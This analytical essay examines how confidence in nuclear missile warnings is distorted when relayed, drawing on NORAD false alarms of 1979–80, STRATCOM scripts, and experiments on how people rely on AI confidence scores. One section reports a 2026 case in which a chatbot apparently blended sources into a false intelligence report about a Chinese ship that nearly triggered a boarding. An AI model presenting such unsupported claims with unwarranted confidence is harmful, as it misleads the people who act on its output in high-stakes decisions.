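Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that accompanies *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass missile attack. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed signs that didn't fit a real attack. The radars and satellites were working normally but detected no launches. The conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. By then,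 ten fighters had taken off in response, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without him.

Accounts differ on what NORAD concluded. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD assessed after eight minutes that *no* strategic attack was under way.

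The second version is much more likely. By Brown's account, the conference had already dismissed the warning by then, and officers saw no need for a missile attack conference. The eight minutes may mark a formal NORAD assessment that followed. If so, the headline reverses the assessment's meaning, perhaps because someone dropped the "no" from "no confidence", which was probably NORAD's lowest grade.

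Later accounts of the incident also differ in how much doubt they convey. By late December, NORAD officers were telling Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. This could be consistent with Brown's memo, since the first anomalies appeared within a minute. But people who know how an alarm ended may remember being surer than they were. The fighters and the command aircraft don't show how sure the officers were, because such precautions can make sense even when an attack is unlikely.

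The cover note for Defense Secretary Brown's memo to Carter left out Brown's doubts. Brown wrote that the incident caused him "real concern" and that he did not want to minimize the errors, although he found the overall response reassuring. The cover note, drafted for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, concluded that the system had been "vindicated". William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, recommended sending Carter the full memo too, "if only for the record".

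Officials told the press that officers had treated the alert skeptically and not considered it urgent enough to notify top leaders, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). This reassurance alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who was particularly worried by the report that American leaders had not been told. He wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". The State Department added a new error when it briefed NATO allies, attributing the fighters' takeoff to an earlier alert that had not happened.

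In another version, the warning reached the White House. The National Security Archive quotes the memoir of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, who recounts a story Brzezinski told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. If this account is accurate, officers doubted the warning within a minute, but Brzezinski did not learn of any doubt until the third call.

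The story may not be accurate. According to *On June 3, 1980, warning displays at the Strategic Air Command*, a forum post by mahatmakanejeeves, Odom's notes raise questions about whether the call happened, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms. A forum post is weak evidence, but the June 1980 alarm fits parts of the story. It happened early in the morning, the reported number of missiles jumped suddenly, and Odom listened to the conference, which he described as "eerie".

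### Certainty about the repair

Brown told Carter in November 1979 that new rules for connecting the test computer had made another such incident impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data twice in two days, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). On 5 March, a general was monitoring a check of a Pave Paws radar when the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. Staff recognized the error immediately. A similar error occurred the next day during a test involving a warning satellite, also with a general supervising.

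These errors took a different route from the one in November, so Brown's rule may have worked as intended. But he had promised more than the rule could ensure. On 14 March, NORAD's commander still didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the November alarm, though he too reported that new safeguards would prevent a repetition. After more false alerts in June, Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

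### The Kurile launch of March 1980

In the Kurile launch, the sensors correctly detected the two missiles, but it was uncertain where they would land. The display showed a "fan" for each missile, the area its projected track might cover, and one fan reached North America. The fan was in effect a range of possibilities, and the most dangerous part of it was enough to trigger a threat assessment conference.

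Odom joined the conference call within a minute. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), he told Brzezinski that the officers "might have avoided" the conference, but that what he had heard on the line convinced him it was prudent. The shorter version for a daily report keeps the times, the geography and the assurance that the procedures worked, but leaves out both of these points. Its reader would not learn that an informed listener had considered whether the officers raised the alarm too quickly.

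Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the conference, and the president's emergency aircraft started rolling as the conference began. Some consequences of the warning therefore didn't depend on how well anyone explained it.

### The false alerts of May and June 1980

NORAD's computers routinely sent other command centers a message that gave the number of missiles detected, normally 000. On 3 June 1980, a fault replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the message reported 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200. These numbers looked as definite as counts from sensors, and nothing in the message showed that a failing component had produced them.

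Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Officers took the response no further because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Staff had ignored a six-second alarm caused by the same component on 28 May.

After the second alarm, engineers modified the software to detect a repeat of the error. The error recurred on 6 June, and the modification did not immediately identify it. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. Officers kept the response below the level of a threat assessment conference and the president's aircraft did not move, although some bomber crews started their engines again. The officers had presumably become more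 skeptical because they knew about the fault. Their skepticism was reasonable, but it could have led them to dismiss a real attack that looked similar.

The explanation became more certain as it moved toward the public. On 14 June, Assistant Defense Secretary Gerald Dinneen told Brown that a "suspect integrated circuit" was the most likely cause, though investigators were not completely sure. A few days later, Dinneen briefed the press on the failure of a 46-cent chip. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

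Brown also described the danger differently to different audiences. After the three incidents, he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". In a memo suggesting answers to reporters' questions, he wrote that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". He could have believed both that the warning system needed urgent repair and that people would catch its errors. But three false alarms could not establish that there was "no chance" of such actions in any future alarm.

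The repairs focused on the messages between command centers. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, expected new message formats and checks on outgoing messages to prevent similar alerts. After the 3 June alarm, NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon set up a continuous telephone conference. Special alarms would prompt staff to check incoming warning messages. NORAD's commander would have to determine that the country was under attack before forces took more than basic precautions.

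### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

In September 1983, a Soviet early warning computer reported an apparent American missile launch. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it false and did not alert his superiors. The computer reportedly gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. The evidence for that rating is weaker than the evidence for the American cases, which official memos documented in the following days and weeks.

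If the rating was as reported, Petrov replaced a computer warning of the highest confidence with his own judgment that it was false, and Soviet leaders did not have to act on either. He was right, but that doesn't show that withholding an alarm is a good rule, because an officer who did the same during a real attack would have deprived the leaders of their warning. It would have been safer, at least in principle, to report both the computer's warning, with its rating, and the duty officer's belief that it was false.

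### A script with no place for doubt

STRATCOM's 2011 instruction is meant to prevent officers from improvising. The unit that first detects a theater missile must open a conference call and follow a script, which Hayes quotes. The speaker gives the unit's call sign and announces a missile launch report. The speaker then says whether the launch is single or multiple, names the country nearest the launch point and, if the regional command requires it, lists the areas at risk. Then the unit or the Missile Warning Center polls the listeners to confirm that they heard.

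The released script has no field for a probability, an assessment level or the number of sensors that agree. It gives the number of missiles only as "single" or "multiple", so a listener could not tell 2 from 200. During drills, the speaker must begin with "exercise, exercise, exercise" to mark the event as unreal. The false data that entered the live system in November 1979 carried no such marker.

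The Missile Warning Center in Colorado receives the report at the same time as the regional forces, so it can't filter out a false one first. It must then establish whether the event is real, provide a "worst case" scenario and identify "known false information". Its summary must give the most accurate information it has, which could include doubts, but the rules Hayes quotes contain no wording for information that is merely suspect. A unit that discovers it has sent a false report must cancel it at once by data message and by voice. A commander could therefore hear a definite launch report and then a definite cancellation, without hearing any doubt in between.

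This suits theater warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty, and a listener who knows that can allow for what the speaker leaves out. A script also prevents a nervous officer from exaggerating. The danger comes when a worst case is passed to people who don't know it is one. A national official might take "multiple launches" as an estimate of what has happened, when the speaker meant the most that could have happened.

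Caution can also build up if several people add it in turn. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent chance of attack, and each of three officers doubles the odds before passing the estimate on, to be on the safe side:

| Who reports it | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10% |
| First officer | 18% |
| Second officer | 31% |
| Third officer | 47% |

Each of the three made only a modest change, but together they raised the reported chance of an attack from unlikely to nearly even. The president can't correct for this without knowing how many people adjusted the estimate and by how much. The figures are invented, and nothing in the released papers shows officers adjusting numbers this way. But a rule to report worst cases pushes every speaker in the same direction.

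STRATCOM has stricter rules for strategic warning, the kind that goes to the president, and the scripts for it may include the assessment level. But if the data lines or NORAD's computers fail, the sensor crews must report by voice. They read out the data in prescribed formats, and anything the format doesn't cover is passed on only if someone thinks to mention it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

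In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying "components of a nuclear weapons program" (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). According to CNN's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

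Only an outline of AI's role is public. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account, in which an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the military's usual report format. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

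It isn't public which chatbot the analyst used, what the analyst asked, or whether the answer included a warning or a level of confidence. The analyst might have deleted a "possibly", or the chatbot might never have written one. The accounts do support the conclusion that the format made the claim look more reliable than it was. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states that the report looked like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate.

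Readers usually take a standard format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the evidence. A language model can now reproduce the format, including any confidence level it requires, even if no one has assessed the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to explain their uncertainty. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

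News coverage of the case changed it further. CNN's phrase "components of a nuclear weapons program" could include equipment for making nuclear material. The Maritime Executive at one point shortens it to "nuclear weapons components", which sounds more like parts of a bomb. CNN's text, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), says officials discovered the problem in a report by a special operations analyst, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered it. The writers made these changes despite having hours to check a published article, far more time than the seconds a relay officer has.

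The report about the ship was not a nuclear warning, but boarding the ship would have been a confrontation between two nuclear powers. Such a confrontation can make people assume a higher chance of attack when they judge a later missile alarm. An analyst who had read the report might have thought a Chinese attack more likely, and that belief could have stayed in an estimate after the military withdrew the report. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern, that AI in and around the nuclear command system could give leaders false confidence in their information.

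### What stopped the errors

In November 1979 and June 1980, officers at other command centers could compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. Brown credited these connections with revealing the 1979 anomalies so quickly. In the ship case, officials went back to the intelligence behind the report. Each time, people corrected the warning by checking the evidence, and a more carefully worded summary would not have replaced that check.

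An automated summary can weaken this protection if it replaces access to the evidence. Three advisers who read the same summary may seem to confirm one another, although they have only one source. If they each remove different qualifiers, they might even mistake the small differences between their versions for a sign that they reached their views independently.

### How often does this happen?

These cases cannot show how often people distort a warning's confidence. They are known because officials wrote memos about alarms that had caused trouble, and researchers asked the government to release them. A routine report in which every officer passed on the doubts correctly would have left few records. Hayes counts only six threat assessment conferences in Marsh's figures, so the four described here may be most of those from the period. The cases do not include the far more common missile display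 conferences, which officers usually ended without escalation.

The cases also don't set an upper limit on how often such errors happen. The public first learned of the 28 May 1980 alarm decades later, from a declassified memo. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency about them. CNN's sources said comparable AI errors had happened before but gave no public count.

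Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many warnings people relayed, and no current figures are public. Hayes cites an estimate of six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the warning satellites. Even at one shift a day, that would be more than 2,000 missiles a year. Seven alarms from four years of the Cold War are very weak evidence of how accurately people relay thousands of modern warnings.

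Every case here also ended as a false alarm, so none of them shows what happens to confidence during a real attack, when officers might keep doubting a warning after the evidence no longer supports doubt. An exercise could measure both overconfidence and excessive doubt by giving the first officer a known probability of attack, recording the calls, and asking the last listener what probability they heard.

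## What people do when they see a machine's confidence

A confidence figure can lead to a worse decision even when it reaches its reader unaltered. The outcome then depends on reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the machine's advice. Reliance is appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Most experiments on reliance gave members of the public harmless tasks, such as guessing incomes or recognizing cities. A few studied clinicians or intelligence analysts, or used simulated combat.

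### More trust, same accuracy

The original hope was that people would follow a machine when its confidence score was high and trust themselves when it was low. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this on 72 people recruited online. Participants looked at eight facts about someone in the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They could then keep their own answer or switch to an AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, stated as the number of times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

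Without seeing the AI's confidence score, people switched to the AI about equally often at every level of confidence. When they saw the score, they switched more often if it was above 80 percent, even when they had to hand over the case without seeing the AI's answer. But seeing the score did not make their final answers more accurate.

The AI was right 75 percent of the time and the participants 65 percent, and both tended to do worse on the same cases. When the AI's confidence was high, most participants had already given the same answer, so switching to the AI's answer improved accuracy only a little. Participants were still slightly less accurate than the AI when its confidence was low, so relying on their own judgment in those cases did not improve accuracy.

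Stronger models have not removed the problem. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people ten abstract visual puzzles each. The AI was right on six of the ten. People without AI solved 24.6 percent, while the four groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. The group that scored highest also saw the AI's probability for every option, but the differences among the four groups could be due to chance.

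That group did almost exactly as well as the AI alone. Its members corrected 37.5 percent of the AI's wrong answers but accepted only 75.8 percent of its right ones, and the two effects cancelled out. They rated their trust in the display at an average of 4.54 out of 5.

The same researchers tested 80 people on logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Probabilities didn't help there either, with accuracy at 47.0 percent compared with 48.5 percent when people saw only the AI's answer. A written explanation from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5 percent, well above the AI's own 60 percent. The explanation probably helped because readers can check the steps of a logical argument. Most people would find an explanation of an infrared reading much harder to check. In an earlier experiment with 27 people, explanations of the visual puzzles raised confidence without improving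 accuracy.

### When a score can help

An example shows when a confidence score can improve a person's judgment. Suppose a machine is 60 percent sure of half its answers and 90 percent sure of the rest, and both figures are calibrated. Anna and Ben each get 70 percent of the cases right on their own. Anna is equally accurate on both halves, while Ben does worse on the cases where the machine is less sure.

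| | Accuracy when machine is 60% sure | Accuracy when machine is 90% sure | Always follow the machine | Best use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Ben | 55% | 85% | 75% | 75% |

Anna should overrule the machine when its confidence score is 60 percent and follow it when the score is 90 percent. Ben should always follow it, so the score is no use to him. Anna gains because she has information the machine lacks in the cases where it is weak. Ben could gain only if he could identify particular cases where he knew better.

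Zhang and colleagues tried to give people knowledge the AI lacked. They trained a second AI without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told participants that only they had it. This made no significant difference to the results. But losing the fact had lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84 to 83 percent, so participants had very little to contribute. The experiment also had just nine people in each of its eight groups. The arithmetic strongly supports the idea that complementary knowledge makes confidence scores useful, but this experiment barely tested it.

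A program can also use the confidence score without showing it to anyone. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This was calculated after the experiment from the same people's answers, so the gain may be smaller in practice. A warning center could not use the same rule to decide whether an attack is under way, because the rule would let a confident program overrule the officer in the situation where a confident error is most dangerous.

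### How people react to high and low scores

A low confidence score seems to make people more careful, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI that advised them was right 81 percent of the time. The researchers compared images where the AI showed no score with those where it showed a score below 90 percent and those where it showed a score of 90 percent or above.

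Low confidence scores reduced the clinicians' trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and increased diagnosis time by about half. High scores had no significant effect on any of these, although the paper's abstract reports that they substantially increased trust. Diagnostic accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores, which the researchers attribute to overreliance.

The accuracy result is shaky. The paper reports that the 1.5-point drop was statistically significant but that a much larger drop, 8.7 points for low scores, was nowhere near significant. Both estimates come from the same model and the same clinicians, so one of the figures may be a misprint. The clinicians also always saw the images without scores first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Images on which the AI is unsure are often difficult, so clinicians might have taken longer over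 them anyway.

A larger experiment avoided this last problem. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The researchers chose the eight claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, so its certainty score gave no indication of whether a verdict was right. People still used the verdict 62.6 percent of the time when certainty was high and 46.5 percent when it was low. A president would react in much the same way, unless something else on the screen showed that the score was meaningless.

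People in this study did have better evidence, because they could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Of the participants, 64 percent opened both for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants accepted 73.4 percent of the AI's correct verdicts and only 35.7 percent of its wrong ones. Explanations in ordinary language, including ones that gave the reasons for the AI's uncertainty, made no difference to how often people used its verdicts.

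One of the displays called a claim about windmills false "with 31% certainty". The researchers had calculated that figure from how evenly the model's output was split between true and false, so it was not the probability that the verdict was right. A reader who took it as that probability should conclude that the claim was probably true. A warning screen with the same design could show "no attack, 31 percent certainty". One officer might take that as weak reassurance, and another as a 69 percent chance of attack.

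### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Experimenters can also make the confidence score wrong on purpose. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

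In a second experiment, another 126 people learned in advance whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with a numerical example. They then practised on ten photographs and found out after each one whether they had been right.

| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) | Advice adopted, with warning | Gain in accuracy, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
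| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 | 44.9% | 7.0 |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 | 46.1% | 8.0 |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40 percent or more of the benefit of having the AI. Without a warning, only 29 percent of those with the underconfident AI and 26 percent of those with the overconfident one recognized the problem.

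About three-quarters of the people who were warned recognized that the AI's confidence was badly calibrated, but their accuracy hardly improved. People who knew that their AI was overconfident stopped trusting both its confidence scores and its answers, so they followed fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. This is a serious objection to relying on an on-screen caution when a warning system is badly calibrated, because the caution leaves the reader to work out the correction. Engineers would do better to correct the confidence figure before anyone sees it, or to remove it if they can't.

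*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), however, describes an earlier study in which overstating an AI's confidence improved people's accuracy. Both results can be true. If people trust a good machine too little, exaggerating its confidence leads them to better answers. In the city experiment, the exaggeration led people to trust the machine too much.

A designer could exploit this only by knowing in advance how much the reader would discount the score. In a warning system, exaggerations could also add up, as when each officer in a chain raises an estimate to be on the safe side. Li and colleagues warn that adjusting a score to influence its reader could be used to manipulate people, and that the risk is greater when the stakes are high.

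### How a machine's confidence spreads to people

Seeing an AI's confidence score can change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people each made 120 income predictions in three rounds of 40. They worked alone in the first and third rounds and saw an AI's answers and confidence in the second. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4 percent. The participants were right about 64 percent of the time throughout.

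In the second round, participants' confidence in their own answers moved toward 80 percent. People who had been less sure than the AI became surer, and some who had been more sure became less so. This happened even to people who only watched the AI decide. The change partly lasted into the third round, when the AI was gone. For most participants, the new confidence level was further from their real accuracy. In the first round, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, but that link disappeared in the later rounds.

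No group completed all three rounds without the AI, so practice may explain part of the shift. Very high and very low ratings also tend to move toward the middle when people repeat a task. But the shift appeared as soon as the AI was introduced, and participants' accuracy didn't change, so the AI's influence is the most likely main cause.

This makes a warning commander's second opinion less valuable. Suppose the president thinks an attack is as likely as not. The software reports 70 percent, and the commander, who has worked with that software for years, also says 70 percent. If the president treated these as independent judgments, combining them would give 84 percent. If the commander's confidence only reflected the machine's, the president's estimate should stay at 70 percent.

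Recording the commander's judgment before the screen shows the machine's figure would help, but it isn't a complete solution. Participants in this experiment gave their own answers first, but they had already absorbed the AI's confidence from earlier cases.

Telling people after each answer whether they were right weakened the effect. With this feedback, their confidence no longer differed significantly between the first and third rounds. Warning crews can get such feedback on ordinary launches and false alarms, but not on attacks.

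### Hedging in words

A language model might write "I'm not sure this is the right one" instead of giving a number. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the effect of such hedges using recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person described a puzzle piece to an AI, which picked one from 24 similar pieces and reported what it had done. The person could not see the AI's board.

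The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in Britain and asked what they would do next. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36 percent of the time. The groups differed only in what they saw:

| What people saw | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
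| The description plus hedges on about half the AI's real errors | 74% | 36% |
| The description plus hedges when the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, in which the AI often just repeated their own description, people could not tell its correct picks from its wrong ones. When the AI instead said precisely what it had picked, without stating its confidence, the number of errors people accepted fell by more than a quarter. In a missile warning, the equivalent would be to report "two objects, launched from this site, on this course" as well as the label "attack".

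Hedges on real errors worked very well, but the researchers had to know the right answers to place them. A working system would have to use the model's own uncertainty. When the researchers placed hedges that way, 13 of the 42 were on correct pieces, and acceptance of those pieces fell from 87 to 49 percent. Overall, people who saw these hedges did no better than people who saw the description without any, and on average they did somewhat worse. They may also have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that a piece was correct. They accepted 62 percent of the unhedged errors, compared with 56 percent in the group that never saw a hedge, although a gap that small could be chance.

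The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors when the options looked alike. When the researchers gave the AI vaguer instructions, its stated uncertainty rose along with its errors. When they surrounded the right piece with lookalikes, its errors rose from 19 to 50 percent but its uncertainty barely changed. It often chose a lookalike, with almost as much confidence as when it chose the right piece. In missile warning, a test can look like the first launch of an attack, and a good decoy can look like a warhead. If warning software behaved the same way, its confidence would be least informative in these cases.

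### Pictures and colors

Designers like graphics because people can understand them quickly without being good with numbers or fluent in English. Most available comparisons are small, and their results depend on details of the design.

Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared decimals with traffic lights. They asked 104 people, many of them psychology students, to choose the right reply to each of ten customer emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies. For two emails it put the right reply second, and these two show what the colors did:

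| Scores of the top two replies | Colors | Correct with decimals | Correct with colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

In the first case, the red light seems to have warned people off the right answer. In the second, the identical colors showed that the AI could not separate the two replies, so people had to read the emails, whereas the decimals made the reply marked 0.57 look better. This pattern is only suggestive, because the emails also differed in difficulty and the groups differed significantly on a third email for reasons the researchers could not explain. But it fits the way colors, like the official probability words, hide differences within a band and exaggerate small ones across its edge. The colors also didn't make the task feel any easier.

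Shades of gray avoid sharp edges but bring another difficulty. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group. Participants estimated how likely each person was to be a member. Each link showed the probability by a word such as "likely", by its darkness or by its thickness.

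Words conveyed the intended probability better than thickness did, and about as well as darkness. When the same link appeared twice, people were also more consistent with words than with thickness. But estimates varied widely from person to person in all three forms. Dhami and colleagues deliberately didn't explain whether a darker or thicker line meant a higher probability, so a key might have improved the graphics. No group saw numbers, so the study gives no reason to replace a number with shading. It suggests, though, that the shading being considered for American intelligence reports could work about as well as the current words.

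Blurred icons have done better in a simpler task. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task*, had people identify radar contacts as hostile or friendly. People who saw only icons that looked more degraded as the identification became less certain did at least as well as those who also saw numerical probabilities. Such icons let an operator who watches many contacts see at a glance which are doubtful, but they can't help a president who is briefed by telephone.

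Graphics that show a range of outcomes suit quantities better than single events. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) showed people when a bus might arrive. One version was a dot plot in which each dot stood for an equally likely arrival time, and people made better decisions with it than with a written statement of the uncertainty. A similar plot could show when missiles might land or how many there might be. For the chance that an attack is real, it would reduce to 100 dots with some colored, such as 30 colored dots for "30 out of 100". Error bars are a worse choice because people can misread their ends, as some did with the temperature forecasts.

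### Combat identification and graded alarms

Of the military tasks studied in the laboratory, deciding whether to shoot is the closest to a nuclear decision. Soldiers can carry devices that send a signal to a target and identify it as friendly if its transponder replies. If the device gets no reply, it reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

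In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people use a combat identification aid in a simulation and varied its reliability. The half who were told the reliability adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to infer it from experience. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put the reliability on the display itself. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one graphic combined the target's identity with the reliability than when the two appeared separately.

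These results are more encouraging than those from the income task, and the shooters did meet the condition for a useful score. They could see the target, its uniform and its behavior, while the device only detected whether a transponder had replied. They could also make many similar decisions in one session. Air defense operators had a comparable advantage in *Effects of Visualizing Uncertainty on Decision-Making in a Target Identification Scenario* (Riveiro, Helldin and colleagues, 2014). Operators who saw the uncertainty in the sensor data needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification. In a study by McGuirl and Sarter, cited by Rezaeian and colleagues, pilots who saw a system's confidence update continuously were less likely to follow the system blindly.

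An alarm can also show how likely a problem is, instead of only being on or off. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested alarms that used colors or a synthetic voice to signal several levels of likelihood. Participants kept a moving target aligned while checking a set of numbers for signs of trouble. The graded alarms helped them divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding mental effort. In some later experiments, this kind of information helped operators rely on the machine appropriately and perform better, but in others, operators still didn't trust or depend on it.

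NORAD's assessment level is in effect a graded alarm, so it matters what its top grade means. In the earlier peacetime example, a million days produced about one real alarm and 100 false ones. Suppose those alarms were split into two grades, and the higher one, "likely", caught nine in ten of the real alarms and one in ten of the false ones. It would cover about 0.9 real alarms and 10 false ones, so "likely" would mean an 8 percent chance of attack. The lower grade would mean about 0.1 percent. The grades would be excellent for deciding which alarm to examine first, but the word "likely" would badly overstate the chance of attack. Officers who had seen ten false "likely" alarms might also stop taking that grade seriously, even though it carried roughly 80 times the risk of the lower grade.

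### Who knows something the machine doesn't?

A console operator often knows things the software doesn't. For example, the operator may know that a receiver was repaired that morning or that a test is in progress. A low confidence score would show when such knowledge matters most. This advantage disappears if the software already has all these facts or if an upgrade hides the raw data. Like Ben in the example, the operator would then have nothing to add to the score.

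The warning commander is in the best position to judge a machine's confidence score, because the commander receives reports from satellites, radar and intelligence staff. A low score from the infrared software is useful to someone who can see that the radar shows nothing. But the Pentagon's proposed warning software would merge these sources, and the more it merges, the less information the commander has that the software lacks. A better merged estimate might be worth that loss, but the commander's approval would no longer be much of a check. The screen would also have to list the sources behind the score, so that the commander didn't count an intelligence report again when the score already included it.

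A president cannot judge whether a heat plume is a missile, so a confidence score attached to the label "missile" is useless to them. The president may still know something about the adversary that the analysts don't, but can use that knowledge to improve the estimate only if the briefing shows the base rate.

It also makes sense to give presidents a probability even when they know nothing the machine doesn't. In nearly all these experiments, a good decision meant a correct answer, and errors in either direction were equally bad. A president instead has to compare the probability with the threshold for each possible action, which doesn't require correcting the machine. The probability must be calibrated, though, because a president with no other evidence has nothing to check it against.

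## How time pressure changes what is understood

Several experiments have given people a time limit while an AI advised them. These experiments measured how closely people followed the advice and how accurate their answers were, but not what probability they thought the machine had stated. The results are therefore better evidence of how a deadline changes people's use of a machine's output than of how it changes their understanding of it.

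### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Pathologists often estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable when that percentage is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts do this for 20 images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they did half the images against a ten-second countdown.

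To measure reliance, the researchers compared each expert's estimate with the AI's help to the one the same expert had made alone:

weight on AI = distance moved / (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

An expert who said 20 percent alone, saw the AI's 40 percent and then said 30 percent had given it a weight of 0.5.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
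| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average weight on the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The increase in weight was statistically significant (p = 0.017). The countdown did not make experts abandon a correct judgment more often. When they did abandon one, they ended up further from the truth with the countdown than without it, but with only 19 cases in each column, that difference could easily be chance. The experts' confidence also barely changed. A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports an average of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

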